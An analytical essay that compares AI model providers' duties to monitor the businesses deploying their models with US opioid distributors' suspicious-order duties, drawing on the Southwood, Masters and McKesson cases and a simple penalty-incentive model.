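# Duties of AI model providers to monitor the businesses that deploy their models

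## The AI supply chain and the drug supply chain

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use them in their own products and also sell access to other businesses, which build the models into tutoring apps, customer-service bots, toys, code editors and other products. The company that develops the model is the model provider, the business that builds it into a product is the deployer, and the person who uses that product is the end user. Providers forbid certain uses of their models, but a deployer or its end users may ignore the rules, and the provider may be the only other company able to notice. It is unsettled how hard the provider should have to look, what evidence should lead it to question, restrict or cut off a customer, and when it should pay for harm the customer causes.

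American law has dealt with a similar problem in medicine. Since 1971, a federal rule has required wholesalers that ship opioids and other addictive drugs to pharmacies to watch for suspicious orders. Regulators, companies and local governments have fought over what this duty requires, and the records of those disputes contain evidence of how suppliers behave when they must police their own paying customers. How much of this evidence applies to AI depends on how the two supply chains work.

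### From the model provider to the end user

When a deployer buys access in this way, the model stays on the servers of the provider or a cloud company. The deployer's software sends requests to the model and receives replies through an application programming interface (API). For example, when a child types a question into a company's homework app, the app adds the company's instructions (be patient, keep to the syllabus, decline other subjects), sends everything to the provider, and shows the child the reply. The company pays according to how much it uses the model.

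*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares ways of supplying AI models by who has the skill, power and access to deal with risks. A developer that provides access through an API keeps a high level of control because it can impose technical as well as legal limits on use. The deployer may understand the model in outline but lack the specialists to monitor it or correct its errors. The developer has less control when it hands over the model itself, and least when anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

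A cloud reseller often stands between the model developer and the business that deploys the model. Amazon Web Services, for example, offers models from several developers on one platform, and each developer has its own rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules of 30 developers and found that Anthropic's matched those of each of the other six developers on Amazon's platform in fewer than 60 percent of the categories studied. Amazon would therefore have to enforce several different sets of rules at once, and Klyman saw little evidence that such platforms had set up filters to do this.

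The chain can be longer still. The enterprise agreement of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, allows for customers whose own end users build the model into further products. Under the agreement, xAI has no direct contract with those end users, and the customer is responsible to xAI for each of them.

The provider sees the traffic between the deployer's product and the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, though some customers obtain an exemption. Such logs can show both the deployer's instructions and the end user's messages, but not the rest of the product, such as the advertising, the age check or, for a toy, the packaging. The deployer can see and change all of these. It can also rewrite its instructions and add its own filters, and some providers let it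 fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), but it cannot change the underlying model itself.

End users see only the product and may not know whose model it uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires deployers to tell people when AI helped produce certain high-risk advice, such as legal or medical advice, but does not require them to name Anthropic or the model. Knowledge of what goes wrong is therefore spread among the companies and users in the chain. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommends that developers tell deployers what a model is for and that deployers report back what they changed and what happened.

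### How a provider can act on a deployer

The basic tool is the acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the provider makes binding by including it in its contract or license. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while the Technology Innovation Institute's, in the United Arab Emirates, had six. All 30 banned illegal content, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. The number of restrictions is a poor measure of strictness, because a general ban on breaking the law covers many uses that a policy doesn't list.

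A provider may have no contract with end users, so it reaches them through the deployer. Anthropic's commercial terms from 2024 or earlier required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information and to use reasonable efforts to make their users comply. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account. It also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, that is, to cover OpenAI's costs and damages, when an outsider brings a claim over the customer's application. Such an indemnity settles which of the two companies pays, but it does not bind an injured person who never signed it. Klyman regards acceptable use policies as a way for developers to shift responsibility onto users, and adds that developers rarely disclose how they enforce these policies.

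Some contract terms work as incentives. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but customers lose this protection if they disable or ignore the relevant safety features.

In 2022, OpenAI moved from checking deployers before supplying them to monitoring them afterwards. According to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers no longer had to wait for approval of their applications from October 2022, and automated and manual monitoring replaced registration of applications that November. OpenAI has since brought back prior review for a narrower group. Under the policies in force from November 20, 2026, a platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs approval first, but a business that only builds a model into its own application does not.

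Monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out a ladder of responses for GPT-5, aimed at risky biology and chemistry:

- OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs further checks, and release nothing if the request fails them.
- If a business repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold, its requests return an error and OpenAI emails a warning.
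- If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the business loses access to the model.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar measures for hacking. OpenAI can temporarily suspend a customer's access while it reviews activity that passes certain thresholds, though the guide gives no figures for them. The company acknowledges it will sometimes flag legitimate security research, and customers can contact it to have access restored.

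Who loses access depends on how much information about its users the deployer has given the provider. A deployer can attach to each request a "safety identifier", a scrambled code that stands for one end user without naming that person. OpenAI can then block only that user. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire business, including customers who did nothing wrong. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, and it asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Intermediaries can also relay the identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) explains how a business using Vercel's gateway can send them to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

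The contracts leave providers wide discretion over the last step. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit its requests, or suspend or terminate its access on mere suspicion of a violation. OpenAI may withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Its agreement with businesses is somewhat tighter. Under that agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer if the customer breaks the agreement or the policies, if the law requires it, or if there is a security emergency. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice but may act without notice when it has to. If a single end user causes the problem, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that account and step in itself if the customer does not act promptly.

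### From the drug manufacturer to the patient

The opioid supply chain has more participants, and nearly all of them are licensed. A manufacturer makes the tablets, and a distributor (the trade's word for a wholesaler) buys them in bulk and ships them to pharmacies. A pharmacist dispenses them to a patient who has a doctor's prescription. The distributor fills the pharmacy's orders but never meets the patient and does not ordinarily read the prescription.

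Congress created the present system of drug control with the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The Justice Department's Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* (2018) describes the act's two competing aims, which are to keep controlled drugs available for medicine and research and to prevent diversion, the passing of lawfully supplied drugs into illicit use. The act sorts substances into five schedules. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Prescription opioids such as oxycodone are in lower schedules, which permit medical use under controls.

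The system depends on registration. With some exceptions, anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses a controlled substance must register with the DEA, generally with a separate registration for each principal place of business. Manufacturers and distributors renew every year, and dispensers every one to three years. The DEA considers whether a registration is consistent with the public interest and can suspend or revoke one that is not. According to the Congressional Research Service, there were more than 1.73 million registrants in 2018.

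Distribution is lawful only among these registrants, an arrangement lawyers call the "closed system". Each registrant must keep records, secure its stock and report certain information to the DEA, so that some registrant can account for a drug from its manufacture until it reaches a patient or is destroyed. The DEA also sets annual production quotas for certain drugs. Patients do not need to register, because the drug leaves the closed system when it reaches them.

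Registration identifies a customer but does not show what the customer does with the tablets. The Congressional Research Service gives two examples of diversion, and both concern people inside the system: distributors that sell blindly to rogue pharmacies, and practitioners who write prescriptions with no legitimate medical purpose.

### The 1971 rule on suspicious orders

The federal regulation that addresses this weakness, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), dates from April 1971, and its text appears in the DEA's *Section 1301.74 Other security controls for non-practitioners*. A registrant must "design and operate a system" that alerts it to suspicious orders for controlled substances, and must inform the DEA's field office for its area when it discovers them. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size, those "deviating substantially from a normal pattern", and those of unusual frequency.

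A made-up pharmacy shows how the three criteria differ. It normally orders 5,000 oxycodone tablets once a month, along with a broad range of other medicines. An order for 20,000 tablets would be unusual in size, and four orders of 5,000 in one month would be unusual in frequency. If the pharmacy stopped buying the other medicines and ordered only oxycodone, the order would depart from its normal pattern even if the number of tablets stayed the same.

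The paragraph sets no numerical threshold and leaves unclear whether "unusual" means unusual for this pharmacy or for pharmacies like it. The word "include" suggests that other kinds of order can be suspicious as well. The text does not explicitly require the distributor to question the pharmacy or hold the shipment, though the DEA and the courts later drew those duties from it. The current paragraph on thefts and significant losses, in the same section, is more precise. It requires written notice within one business day and lists six factors for judging whether a loss is significant.

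The section also requires an identity check. If a distributor does not know that a customer is registered, it must make a good-faith inquiry with the DEA or the state agency before shipping, which amounts to looking up a license.

### The two chains compared

| | Prescription opioids | AI models sold through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Licensed: pharmacies must register with the DEA | Unlicensed as a rule: a business accepts the provider's terms and pays, with prior approval for some uses |
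| Product | Countable: tablets, with production quotas for certain drugs | Hard to count usefully: providers meter requests for billing, but volume does not show what a reply contains or how someone uses it |
| What the supplier sees | The pharmacy's orders (drug, quantity, date), but ordinarily no prescriptions or patients | By default, prompts and replies, but not the finished product and seldom the end user's identity |
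| Who else is watching | The DEA, state agencies, prescribers and pharmacists | The deployer, sometimes a cloud reseller, regulators of the deployer's own trade, outside researchers and journalists |
| Reports to a regulator | Suspicious orders, thefts and significant losses go to the DEA | No agency has the DEA's role; OpenAI and Anthropic report child sexual abuse material to outside bodies |

The two supply chains also differ in who can change the product and how quickly a cut-off takes effect. A drug distributor ships a product that somebody else designed and cannot alter it, whereas a model provider that sells through its own API is both manufacturer and distributor and can retrain the model or add a filter. A cloud reseller's position is closer to the drug distributor's. When a distributor stops shipments to a pharmacy, the pharmacy still has the tablets on its shelf. A model provider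 handles each request as it arrives, so cutting off a deployer takes effect at the next request, and the deployer's honest users lose access along with the rest.

Five questions apply to a supplier in either trade:

1. What must the supplier look at? A distributor could rely on its own order book or visit the pharmacy. A provider could scan traffic or buy the finished product and try it.
2. What counts as suspicious? The test might be a fixed quantity, a departure from the customer's habits, a comparison with similar customers, or the content of a single message.
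3. What must the supplier then do? It could ask for an explanation, hold the order, report to an authority or end supply, and a rule might also say how quickly.
4. Who bears the cost of error? Missed warnings fall on patients, end users and the people around them. False alarms fall on a pharmacy's genuine patients, or on a deployer whose product stops working.
5. What must be proved to make the supplier pay? A court might require that it knew of the misuse, or only that it was careless. It must also decide whether the supplier caused the harm at all when a doctor, a pharmacist, a deployer or the user made a choice of their own in between.

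## Southwood and Masters: how a one-sentence rule became a duty to investigate

The 1971 rule on suspicious orders set no numerical threshold for "unusual", and its wording stayed the same for decades. But from about 2006, the DEA changed how it interpreted the rule and the statute behind it. The agency came to expect distributors to refuse a suspicious order unless they had first found an innocent explanation.

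Internet pharmacies led to the change. The DEA used the term for pharmacies that filled prescriptions from doctors who had no real relationship with the patient. A buyer typically requested a particular drug and filled in a questionnaire on a website. A doctor working for the site reviewed the answers, perhaps phoned the buyer, and wrote a prescription without an examination. The pharmacy then mailed the tablets. Such a pharmacy could hold a valid state license and DEA registration, so a distributor that checked only these would find nothing wrong.

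### Briefings and letters

In the mid-2000s the DEA began a briefing program called the Distributor Initiative. Its staff searched ARCOS, the database to which manufacturers and distributors report their sales of controlled drugs, and met individual wholesalers to show them what to look for. Drug Channels' *DEA's Anti-Diversion Strategy* (2008) quotes congressional testimony by Michele Leonhart, then the DEA's acting head, that the agency had also suspended the registrations of seven distributors since the initiative began.

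In September 2006 the DEA (2006) wrote to every registered distributor that, besides reporting suspicious orders, they had to exercise due diligence before filling them. A distributor could not rely on the customer's registration alone. The 1971 rule covers reports, but the DEA derived this second duty from the Controlled Substances Act, which requires the agency to consider whether a distributor maintains effective controls against diversion when it grants or revokes a registration. Distributors later disputed that legal reasoning.

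The letter listed ordering patterns that investigators had seen at rogue pharmacies, such as buying large quantities of a few controlled drugs and little else, or buying the same drug from several distributors. It also suggested ten questions for distributors to ask a pharmacy, including whether a few doctors wrote most of the prescriptions and whether a linked website offered to find the buyer a doctor. The DEA told distributors to weigh all the circumstances and attached no scores to the answers.

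In December 2007, the DEA sent a second letter, to manufacturers as well as distributors. The agency explained that distributors should judge whether an order was unusual by comparing it with the customer's past orders, their other customers' orders and orders across the relevant part of the industry. It criticized rigid formulas, such as flagging an order only when it exceeds the previous month's by a set percentage. Such a formula misses a pharmacy that buys enormous quantities from its first day.

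In the same letter, the DEA told distributors that reporting a suspicious order did not end their responsibility, because they also had to analyze the order before completing the sale. The DEA added that it would not endorse any particular monitoring system, and that distributors should no longer treat anything it had told them earlier as approval.

### Southwood Pharmaceuticals

Southwood, a California company, repackaged generic drugs, mainly for doctors who dispensed medicine themselves. It also sold hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, to some ordinary pharmacies, about 7,500 doses a month in total. According to the DEA's *Southwood Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Revocation of Registration* (2007), the company took on Medipharm-Rx, an internet pharmacy in Florida, on December 7, 2005, and sold it about 817,000 doses by the end of the month. An average American retail pharmacy bought about 6,000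 doses a month. Over the following year, Southwood added more than a dozen similar customers and sold the group some 44 million doses.

Before accepting a customer, Southwood checked only its state license and DEA registration. Robert Goodrich, who ran Southwood's operations and regulatory affairs, visited several of the new pharmacies in February 2006. At one of them, Avee, he learned that some prescriptions came from doctors who had not met the patient, and that DEA investigators had visited earlier that day. Avee's managers told him that if a doctor was not entitled to prescribe, the DEA should revoke the doctor's registration. Goodrich later testified that he had similarly assumed the DEA would not let Avee stay in business if it were doing wrong. Avee was relying on the doctors' registrations and Southwood on Avee's, while the DEA was relying on Southwood.

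Southwood had a monitoring system, which it had developed with a DEA investigator when most of its customers were doctors. It flagged customers whose purchases of controlled drugs differed by more than 150 percent from their own six-month average. A pharmacy that bought almost only controlled drugs from the start could hardly trigger it, and controlled drugs made up 98 to 100 percent of what most of the internet pharmacies bought. For four of the first five months, Southwood emailed the DEA that it had no suspicious activity to report.

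On July 17, 2006, Michael Mapes, a DEA official, briefed Southwood by telephone. He explained that four out of five American pharmacies bought fewer than 5,000 doses of hydrocodone a month, and that controlled drugs usually made up 5 to 20 percent of a pharmacy's purchases. The DEA also gave Southwood a table of seven internet pharmacies it was targeting, six of which were Southwood's customers. Goodrich and a colleague asked whether they should stop supplying these customers, and the DEA officials replied that this was a business decision. Southwood kept shipping to all of its internet pharmacies while it made inquiries, and its sales to the three largest rose sharply the next month.

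| Doses of hydrocodone sold, 2006 | Medipharm | Accumed | Avee |
|---|---|---|---|
| July (briefing on the 17th) | 800,340 | 442,000 | 94,000 |
| August | 1,246,560 | 1,267,770 | 506,430 |
| September | 1,450,380 | 503,020 | 695,800 |
| October | 1,009,320 | 393,610 | 537,900 |
| November | 538,290 (first half) | 1,561,582 | 2,111,800 |

The inquiries looked serious, but they led Southwood to drop only three of the 17 pharmacies it questioned. In August Goodrich sent each pharmacy a six-page questionnaire about websites, doctors and examinations, due at the end of the month. One pharmacy answered that its doctors held either a physical examination or a long telephone call, and Goodrich accepted this. Avee's answers contradicted what he had seen there in February. He pointed this out in writing, received a letter describing much the same practices, and went on supplying it. Of the three pharmacies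 Southwood dropped, one never replied and two left most of the form blank, and even these received shipments until late October.

The DEA suspended Southwood's registration in December 2006 and revoked it the following July. The administrative law judge, whose role was to take evidence and recommend a decision, had proposed withdrawing only the company's right to handle hydrocodone. She gave weight to Southwood's cooperation and its new chief operating officer. The DEA's deputy administrator disagreed, noting that sales had continued for more than two months after the new officer arrived.

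Southwood had broken both duties, since it never reported a suspicious order and never held one back while it investigated. It argued that it had kept the DEA informed through its lists of largest purchasers and its ARCOS filings. The deputy administrator answered that these came late, left out several customers and served another purpose. The case therefore did not decide whether a distributor may report a suspicious order and ship it anyway. The principle that a report is not enough comes from the December 2007 letter and from Mapes, who told Southwood that it would still have to decide whether to ship.

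The facts still support the principle. The DEA's table used sales from October 2005, so the agency already knew about these pharmacies by the time of the briefing. Yet Medipharm kept its registration until November 2006. More reports might have helped the investigation, but only a refusal to ship would have stopped the tablets in the meantime. Southwood also had some reason to complain that the DEA would not give it a straight answer. The deputy administrator replied that, according to several courts, the agency had no power to tell a distributor whether to sell.

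### Masters Pharmaceutical

Masters, another wholesaler, had a much better system on paper. In 2009 it settled DEA charges over sales to internet pharmacies by paying $500,000 and promising a new compliance program. Judge Pillard (2017), in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, described how the program was supposed to work:

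1. For each controlled drug, a computer program added up what a pharmacy had ordered in each of the previous six calendar months. The highest monthly total became the pharmacy's limit.
2. The program held the pharmacy's latest order if it pushed the total for 30 days above that limit. It also held an order if the pharmacy had ordered more often than in any of the six months, or if the timing did not fit its habits.
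3. An employee then called the pharmacy, asked for an explanation, wrote it down and checked it independently.
4. The employee obtained a utilization report, a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month, and read the pharmacy's whole file, including notes from any site visit.
5. If the order matched the report and the file looked like that of a legitimate business, Masters could ship. Otherwise it had to report the order to the DEA and refuse it.

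The program held the orders, but employees mostly failed to investigate or report them. The DEA found hundreds of failures in the company's files on seven Florida pharmacies. In some cases, employees shipped a held order in full, with no record that anyone had called the pharmacy. In others, they reduced the order until it no longer triggered the hold, or deleted it, and did not report it.

Pillard saw trimming an order as a way of defeating the rule, because a pharmacy's attempt to buy an unusual amount is strong evidence that it is operating illegally. Trimming reduces the number of tablets shipped, and Masters could present it as caution, but it erases that evidence and leaves the customer free to try another supplier. A model provider that slows down a suspicious deployer's requests without asking questions would make the same mistake.

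When employees did call, they tended to accept what they heard. One pharmacy explained that it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters asked for their names or how many residents they had. Another was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors would prescribe strong opioids. Employees also justified orders as within the pharmacy's limit even though the program had held those orders for exceeding it. Some wrote that they were filling an order "with reservation" but didn't tell the DEA about it.

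The legal dispute was about how much evidence makes an order suspicious. The administrative law judge thought that Masters had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and she found a single violation under that test. The DEA's acting administrator rejected the test and revoked the company's registration. He reasoned that slight or inconclusive evidence can justify suspicion, and that an order that breaks a six-month pattern already fits the rule's description of a suspicious order. Masters objected that its program was deliberately broad and caught many innocent orders, but the court upheld the DEA. Pillard answered that if the program alone could not separate suspicious orders from innocent ones, then doing so depended on the investigation that followed, which the staff routinely skipped.

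A distributor that receives a suspicious order thus has two courses. It can report the order and refuse to ship, in which case it need not investigate at all. Or it can investigate in the hope of shipping, and then it must really do so. Pillard explained what this requires of a company with a system like Masters':

- The employee must write down the customer's explanation, so that somebody can verify it and compare it with what the customer says later.
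- If the doubt concerns how much of a drug the pharmacy sells, the employee must get the utilization report.
- If the explanation conflicts with other information, the employee must investigate further.
- The inquiry must clear up every red flag that gave rise to the suspicion. If one remains, the distributor has to report the order.

Red flags could include facts other than the size, pattern and frequency named in the rule. At several pharmacies, controlled drugs made up 60 percent or more of prescriptions, and at one of them customers paid cash for 85 percent of the controlled drugs. Another pharmacy paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was hard to see how it profited from lawful sales. Masters argued that the rule's three criteria were the only ones, but the court disagreed because the rule introduces them with the word "include".

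The ruling is narrower than some later accounts suggest. The DEA had revoked the registration for failures to report, so the court described the duty to hold or investigate without having to decide whether the DEA had validly created it. The court also deferred to the DEA, asking only whether its reading of its own rule was reasonable and whether substantial evidence supported the findings.

The reasoning also gives distributors an awkward incentive to use less sensitive filters. Masters' manual described the program as holding every order that met the rule's criteria, and the DEA used this against the company. A more sensitive filter therefore creates more orders that the distributor must either report or investigate. The DEA's warning about rigid formulas works against this incentive, but an agency can find an ignored alert in a company's files much more easily than an order that the filter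 should have held but didn't. The same problem would arise if a regulator judged model providers by how they handled their own classifiers' warnings.

### Who should have said what "unusual" means

Masters' broader objection was to how the duty was created. American agencies normally publish a draft of a binding regulation and consider public comments before adopting it. The regulations adopted this way required distributors to check a customer's registration and report suspicious orders. Masters argued that the duty to investigate before shipping first appeared in the Southwood decision, and that the DEA then enlarged it in Masters' own case. Pillard did not resolve this objection because the DEA had relied on the existing reporting duty. In her view, the detailed steps added no new requirement and only explained what it takes to clear an order by investigation.

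Distributors also had trouble finding out in advance whether their systems were good enough. In the 2009 settlement, the DEA promised to review Masters' program and give written notice of any defects. Its investigators came in August 2009, when the program was a few days old, and said it could work if Masters implemented it properly. The DEA sent no written notice afterward. Masters claimed it had taken the silence as approval, but the court found no sign that the company had relied on the review, because its staff never followed the procedure the DEA had reviewed.

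The DEA's answer to the demand for figures is that the distributor is better placed to judge. In its proposal to rewrite the rule (Federal Register, 2020), the agency argued that methods of diversion change constantly and that registrants know their customers best. A rogue pharmacy would also know from a published limit how much it could safely order, though the DEA did not rely on this argument.

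A distributor can visit a pharmacy, ask who prescribes and see what else it buys. But for years only the DEA could see a pharmacy's purchases from every supplier, because suppliers sent their reports to the agency's ARCOS database. In its 2006 letter, the DEA listed buying the same drug from several distributors as a warning sign, but a distributor had little way of detecting this except by asking the pharmacy. The DEA partly addressed this in 2018 with a tool that showed distributors how many suppliers had sold a given drug to a prospective customer in the past six months. In February 2019 it added the amounts, but not the suppliers' names.

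The rule's vagueness does little to excuse Southwood or Masters. Southwood sold one pharmacy more than a hundred times what it usually sold in a month to all its retail pharmacies combined, and Masters ignored criteria it had written itself. The vagueness matters more for an ordinary pharmacy whose orders rise by a third when a pain clinic opens nearby. Neither case establishes what a distributor should do about that customer, beyond asking for an explanation and checking it.

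### The 2018 act and the 2020 proposal

Congress wrote the monitoring and reporting duties into statute in the SUPPORT Act, a broad law on the opioid crisis enacted on October 24, 2018. The act also settled the argument over the word "include" by providing that suspicious orders "may include, but are not limited to" those of unusual size, pattern or frequency. It required the DEA to set up a central database for the reports, which until then had often gone to its field offices in no fixed format and with no reason given. The act's list of duties (operate a monitoring system, obey privacy law, notify the DEA) does not mention holding a shipment.

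The DEA proposed to fill that gap in November 2020. According to the Federal Register notice, distributors had failed in many different ways. Some had no system, some sent in lists of large purchases after they had shipped the drugs, and some reported orders and filled them anyway. The draft introduced the category of an "order received under suspicious circumstances", which covers anything a distributor's system flags or holds, and offered two options for dealing with it:

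- The distributor immediately reports the order to the central database, refuses to ship it and keeps a record.
- The distributor investigates first. If it can dispel every suspicious circumstance within seven calendar days of receiving the order, it may ship without reporting, but must record the specific basis for each conclusion. If it cannot, the order counts as suspicious, and the distributor must report and refuse it.

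This is essentially the choice that the court had described in 2017, with a deadline and paperwork added. The wholesalers' trade group, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, accepted most of the proposal in its *Comments by HDA on the DEA Proposed Rule* (2021). The group backed the two options and the central database, and it welcomed an explicit duty not to ship a reported order, which it said the DEA's regulations had never addressed. It added that most of its members already worked in one of the two ways.

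The Healthcare Distribution Alliance objected mainly to the standards. The draft left "unusual size" and the other old terms unchanged and required distributors to look for "relevant indicators" of diversion without defining diversion. The Alliance warned that such terms might lead a cautious distributor to delay or refuse orders that patients needed. It also wanted at least seven business days to investigate, with extensions, because a site visit or a reply from a state authority could take longer.

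The group also described how a hold can make an innocent customer look worse. Many pharmacies use software that reorders drugs every evening. When a held order doesn't arrive, the software orders the drug again, in a larger quantity to make up the shortfall, and may do so every day until the distributor finishes its inquiry. Each new order looks more suspicious than the last. The group asked that one investigation cover the whole series, which seems sensible.

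Its request that the DEA drop any duty to judge whether a customer is engaged in diversion is less convincing. The group argued that the statute refers to suspicious orders and that investigating crime is the police's job. Yet the red flags in Masters, such as the cash payments and the sales at a loss, were facts about the pharmacy that no single order form would have revealed. The group itself acknowledged that distributors already review customers to decide whether to supply them.

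The DEA has not moved toward setting numerical thresholds since. In guidance from January 2023, it stated that neither the law nor its regulations limit how much of a controlled drug a pharmacy may order, or require suppliers to set such limits. Each supplier decides whether to use thresholds and at what level, without the DEA's involvement. The guidance expressly applies to medicines for opioid addiction, where a limit set too low can cut patients off from treatment.

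It is uncertain whether the 2020 proposal has become law. The 2023 guidance relies on the statute and the existing regulations and does not mention the two options, which suggests that the DEA had not finished the rule by then. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) still gave the same answer in January 2026 and did not mention a new rule. This is only weak evidence that the rule was still unfinished, and it does not cover the rest of 2026. If there is no final rule, the duty to hold or investigate still rests on the general requirement of effective controls, as the DEA has interpreted it in its letters and decisions.

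## McKesson and Mallinckrodt: penalties, profits and repeated failures

The DEA warned managers at McKesson, the largest drug distributor in the United States, in 2005. McKesson paid a penalty and set up a new monitoring program in 2008, then paid more than ten times as much in 2017 for failing to follow that program. The manufacturer Mallinckrodt and the Louisiana wholesaler Morris & Dickson had also received the DEA's letters years before they paid penalties. All three companies knew roughly what the agency wanted, so incentives explain their failures better than vague rules do.

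### McKesson's two settlements

McKesson's first case, like Southwood's, concerned internet pharmacies. At a meeting on September 1, 2005, DEA officials warned McKesson about excessive sales to pharmacies that filled illegal online prescriptions. According to the Department of Justice's *McKesson Corporation Agrees to Pay More than $13 Million to Settle Claims* (2008), three McKesson distribution centers kept filling hundreds of suspicious orders from such pharmacies without reporting them. In May 2008 the company paid $13.25 million without admitting wrongdoing and promised a program to detect diversion and report suspicious orders.

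Under that program, McKesson gave each customer monthly thresholds for controlled drugs and set up three levels of review. The Department of Justice's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* states that the company's distribution center in Aurora, Colorado, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 of them. All 16 concerned a single pharmacy that McKesson had recently dropped as a customer.

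In *Following the Pills*, written for Fortune magazine, Fry (2017) reports the government's explanation that staff had made the thresholds ineffective. They allegedly set some so high that no order would trigger a review, raised others before the customer reached them, and sometimes shipped above the limit without a proper check. Pharmacies obtained increases for reasons such as the Fourth of July or the closure of a nearby pharmacy years earlier. Investigators believed the company was using the increases as a sales tool.

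McKesson denied this. It said it had built a program to find, investigate and drop suspicious customers, and that it sent the DEA examples of their orders afterward. It had also briefed the DEA on the program in 2008 and heard no objection for years. Looking at the whole customer is reasonable, and most of the red flags in the Masters case concerned the customer as a whole. But the program missed a customer it should have caught easily. Between 2008 and 2011, McKesson increased its supply of one strength of oxycodone to Platte Valley Family Pharmacy by 1,469 percent. The manager, Jeffrey Clawson, had previously run a pharmacy that came up in the investigation that led to the 2008 settlement. He later went to prison for his part in an oxycodone ring.

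DEA agents inspected the Aurora center in March 2013. Between June and November 2013, the center reported 2,447 suspicious orders, many of them months or years old, and dropped about 20 independent pharmacies as customers. McKesson had improved its program by then, but the old orders had been in its records all along, so a lack of information cannot explain why it had reported so few earlier.

In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million to settle government allegations of failures at 12 distribution centers. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release*, the company acknowledged only that it had failed to identify or report "certain orders placed by certain pharmacies". It also accepted five years of closer supervision and an independent monitor, the first in a civil settlement of this kind.

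The settlement also restricted shipments from four centers. Under the DEA's *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement* with McKesson, the Aurora center could not ship controlled drugs for three years. Centers in Michigan and Ohio had to stop for two years each, one after the other, but could still supply customers on a permitted list. A center in Florida could not ship one opioid, hydromorphone, for one year, with similar exceptions. If a suspended center received an official order form, it had to pass it to another McKesson center that could still ship. The suspensions were therefore costly and inconvenient but did not force McKesson to give up the customers.

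Cardinal Health, another of the three largest distributors, has a similar record. In 2008 it paid $34 million over claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. In 2012 it lost the right to ship controlled drugs from its Florida warehouse for two years, and in 2016 it paid another $44 million.

Critics often compare these penalties with the companies' revenue. Fry described McKesson as a $192 billion company and estimated that oxycodone and hydrocodone brought in about $2.9 billion in 2015, or 1.5 percent of its revenue. The $150 million penalty was less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue and about 5 percent of one year's sales of those drugs.

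The comparison makes the penalty look smaller than it was, because a wholesaler keeps a thin margin on what it sells. If McKesson kept 2 cents of each dollar (an assumed figure), it earned $58 million a year on these opioids. The settlement covered about eight years, so the penalty came to roughly $19 million a year, or a third of that profit. Most of the sales were presumably lawful. If fewer than a third were suspicious, McKesson paid more in penalties than it earned on the suspicious sales. It might still have made those sales because a penalty seemed unlikely at the time, or because the same pharmacies were also buying other products from it.

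### When it pays to drop a customer

Take a distributor that cares only about money. It drops a customer when

p × F > π

where p is the chance in a given year that the customer's orders will lead to a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and π is the yearly profit from the customer.

Suppose a pharmacy buys $3 million worth of medicines a year and the distributor keeps 2 percent, or $60,000. With a 5 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $50,000, so the distributor continues to supply the pharmacy. At 10 percent, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the distributor stops. The break-even point is 6 percent.

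The distributor has another option, which is to refuse the opioid orders and go on selling the pharmacy everything else. Suppose opioids account for a tenth of the profit, or $6,000. Even with a 1 percent chance of a penalty, the distributor would give up $6,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000, so refusing looks easy. But the pharmacy may respond by moving its whole account to a competitor, and the distributor would then lose the other $54,000 too. If q is the chance that the pharmacy leaves, and refusing removes the risk of a penalty, then refusing pays only when

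p × F > $6,000 + q × $54,000

| Yearly chance of a $1 million penalty | Expected penalty | The distributor refuses the opioid orders if the chance of losing the account is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | below about 7% |
| 5% | $50,000 | below about 81% |
| 10% | $100,000 | anything up to 100% |

Competition therefore matters most when enforcement is weak. When the chance of a penalty is 1 percent, a slight risk of losing the pharmacy is enough to keep the distributor shipping, even though it earns very little from the opioids themselves. Morris & Dickson faced this risk in 2017, when it asked a Louisiana pharmacy, Hephzibah, to deal with its high cash payments and large quantities of opioids. A few days later, a Morris & Dickson employee noted that the pharmacy would "rather change wholesalers than cooperate with our compliance program".

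If every wholesaler expects the same penalty, a rogue pharmacy can't find another supplier and q falls toward zero. Penalizing one company at a time has less effect, since its competitors can pick up the accounts it drops. A model provider faces a similar problem when a deployer can switch to a competitor's model. No American agency uses model providers to police their customers as the DEA uses distributors, so a provider's expected penalty consists mostly of possible lawsuits and bad publicity.

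Delay weakens the penalty further. McKesson settled in 2017 for conduct that went back to 2009. A company that discounts future money at 8 percent a year would treat $1 million due in eight years as worth about $540,000 today.

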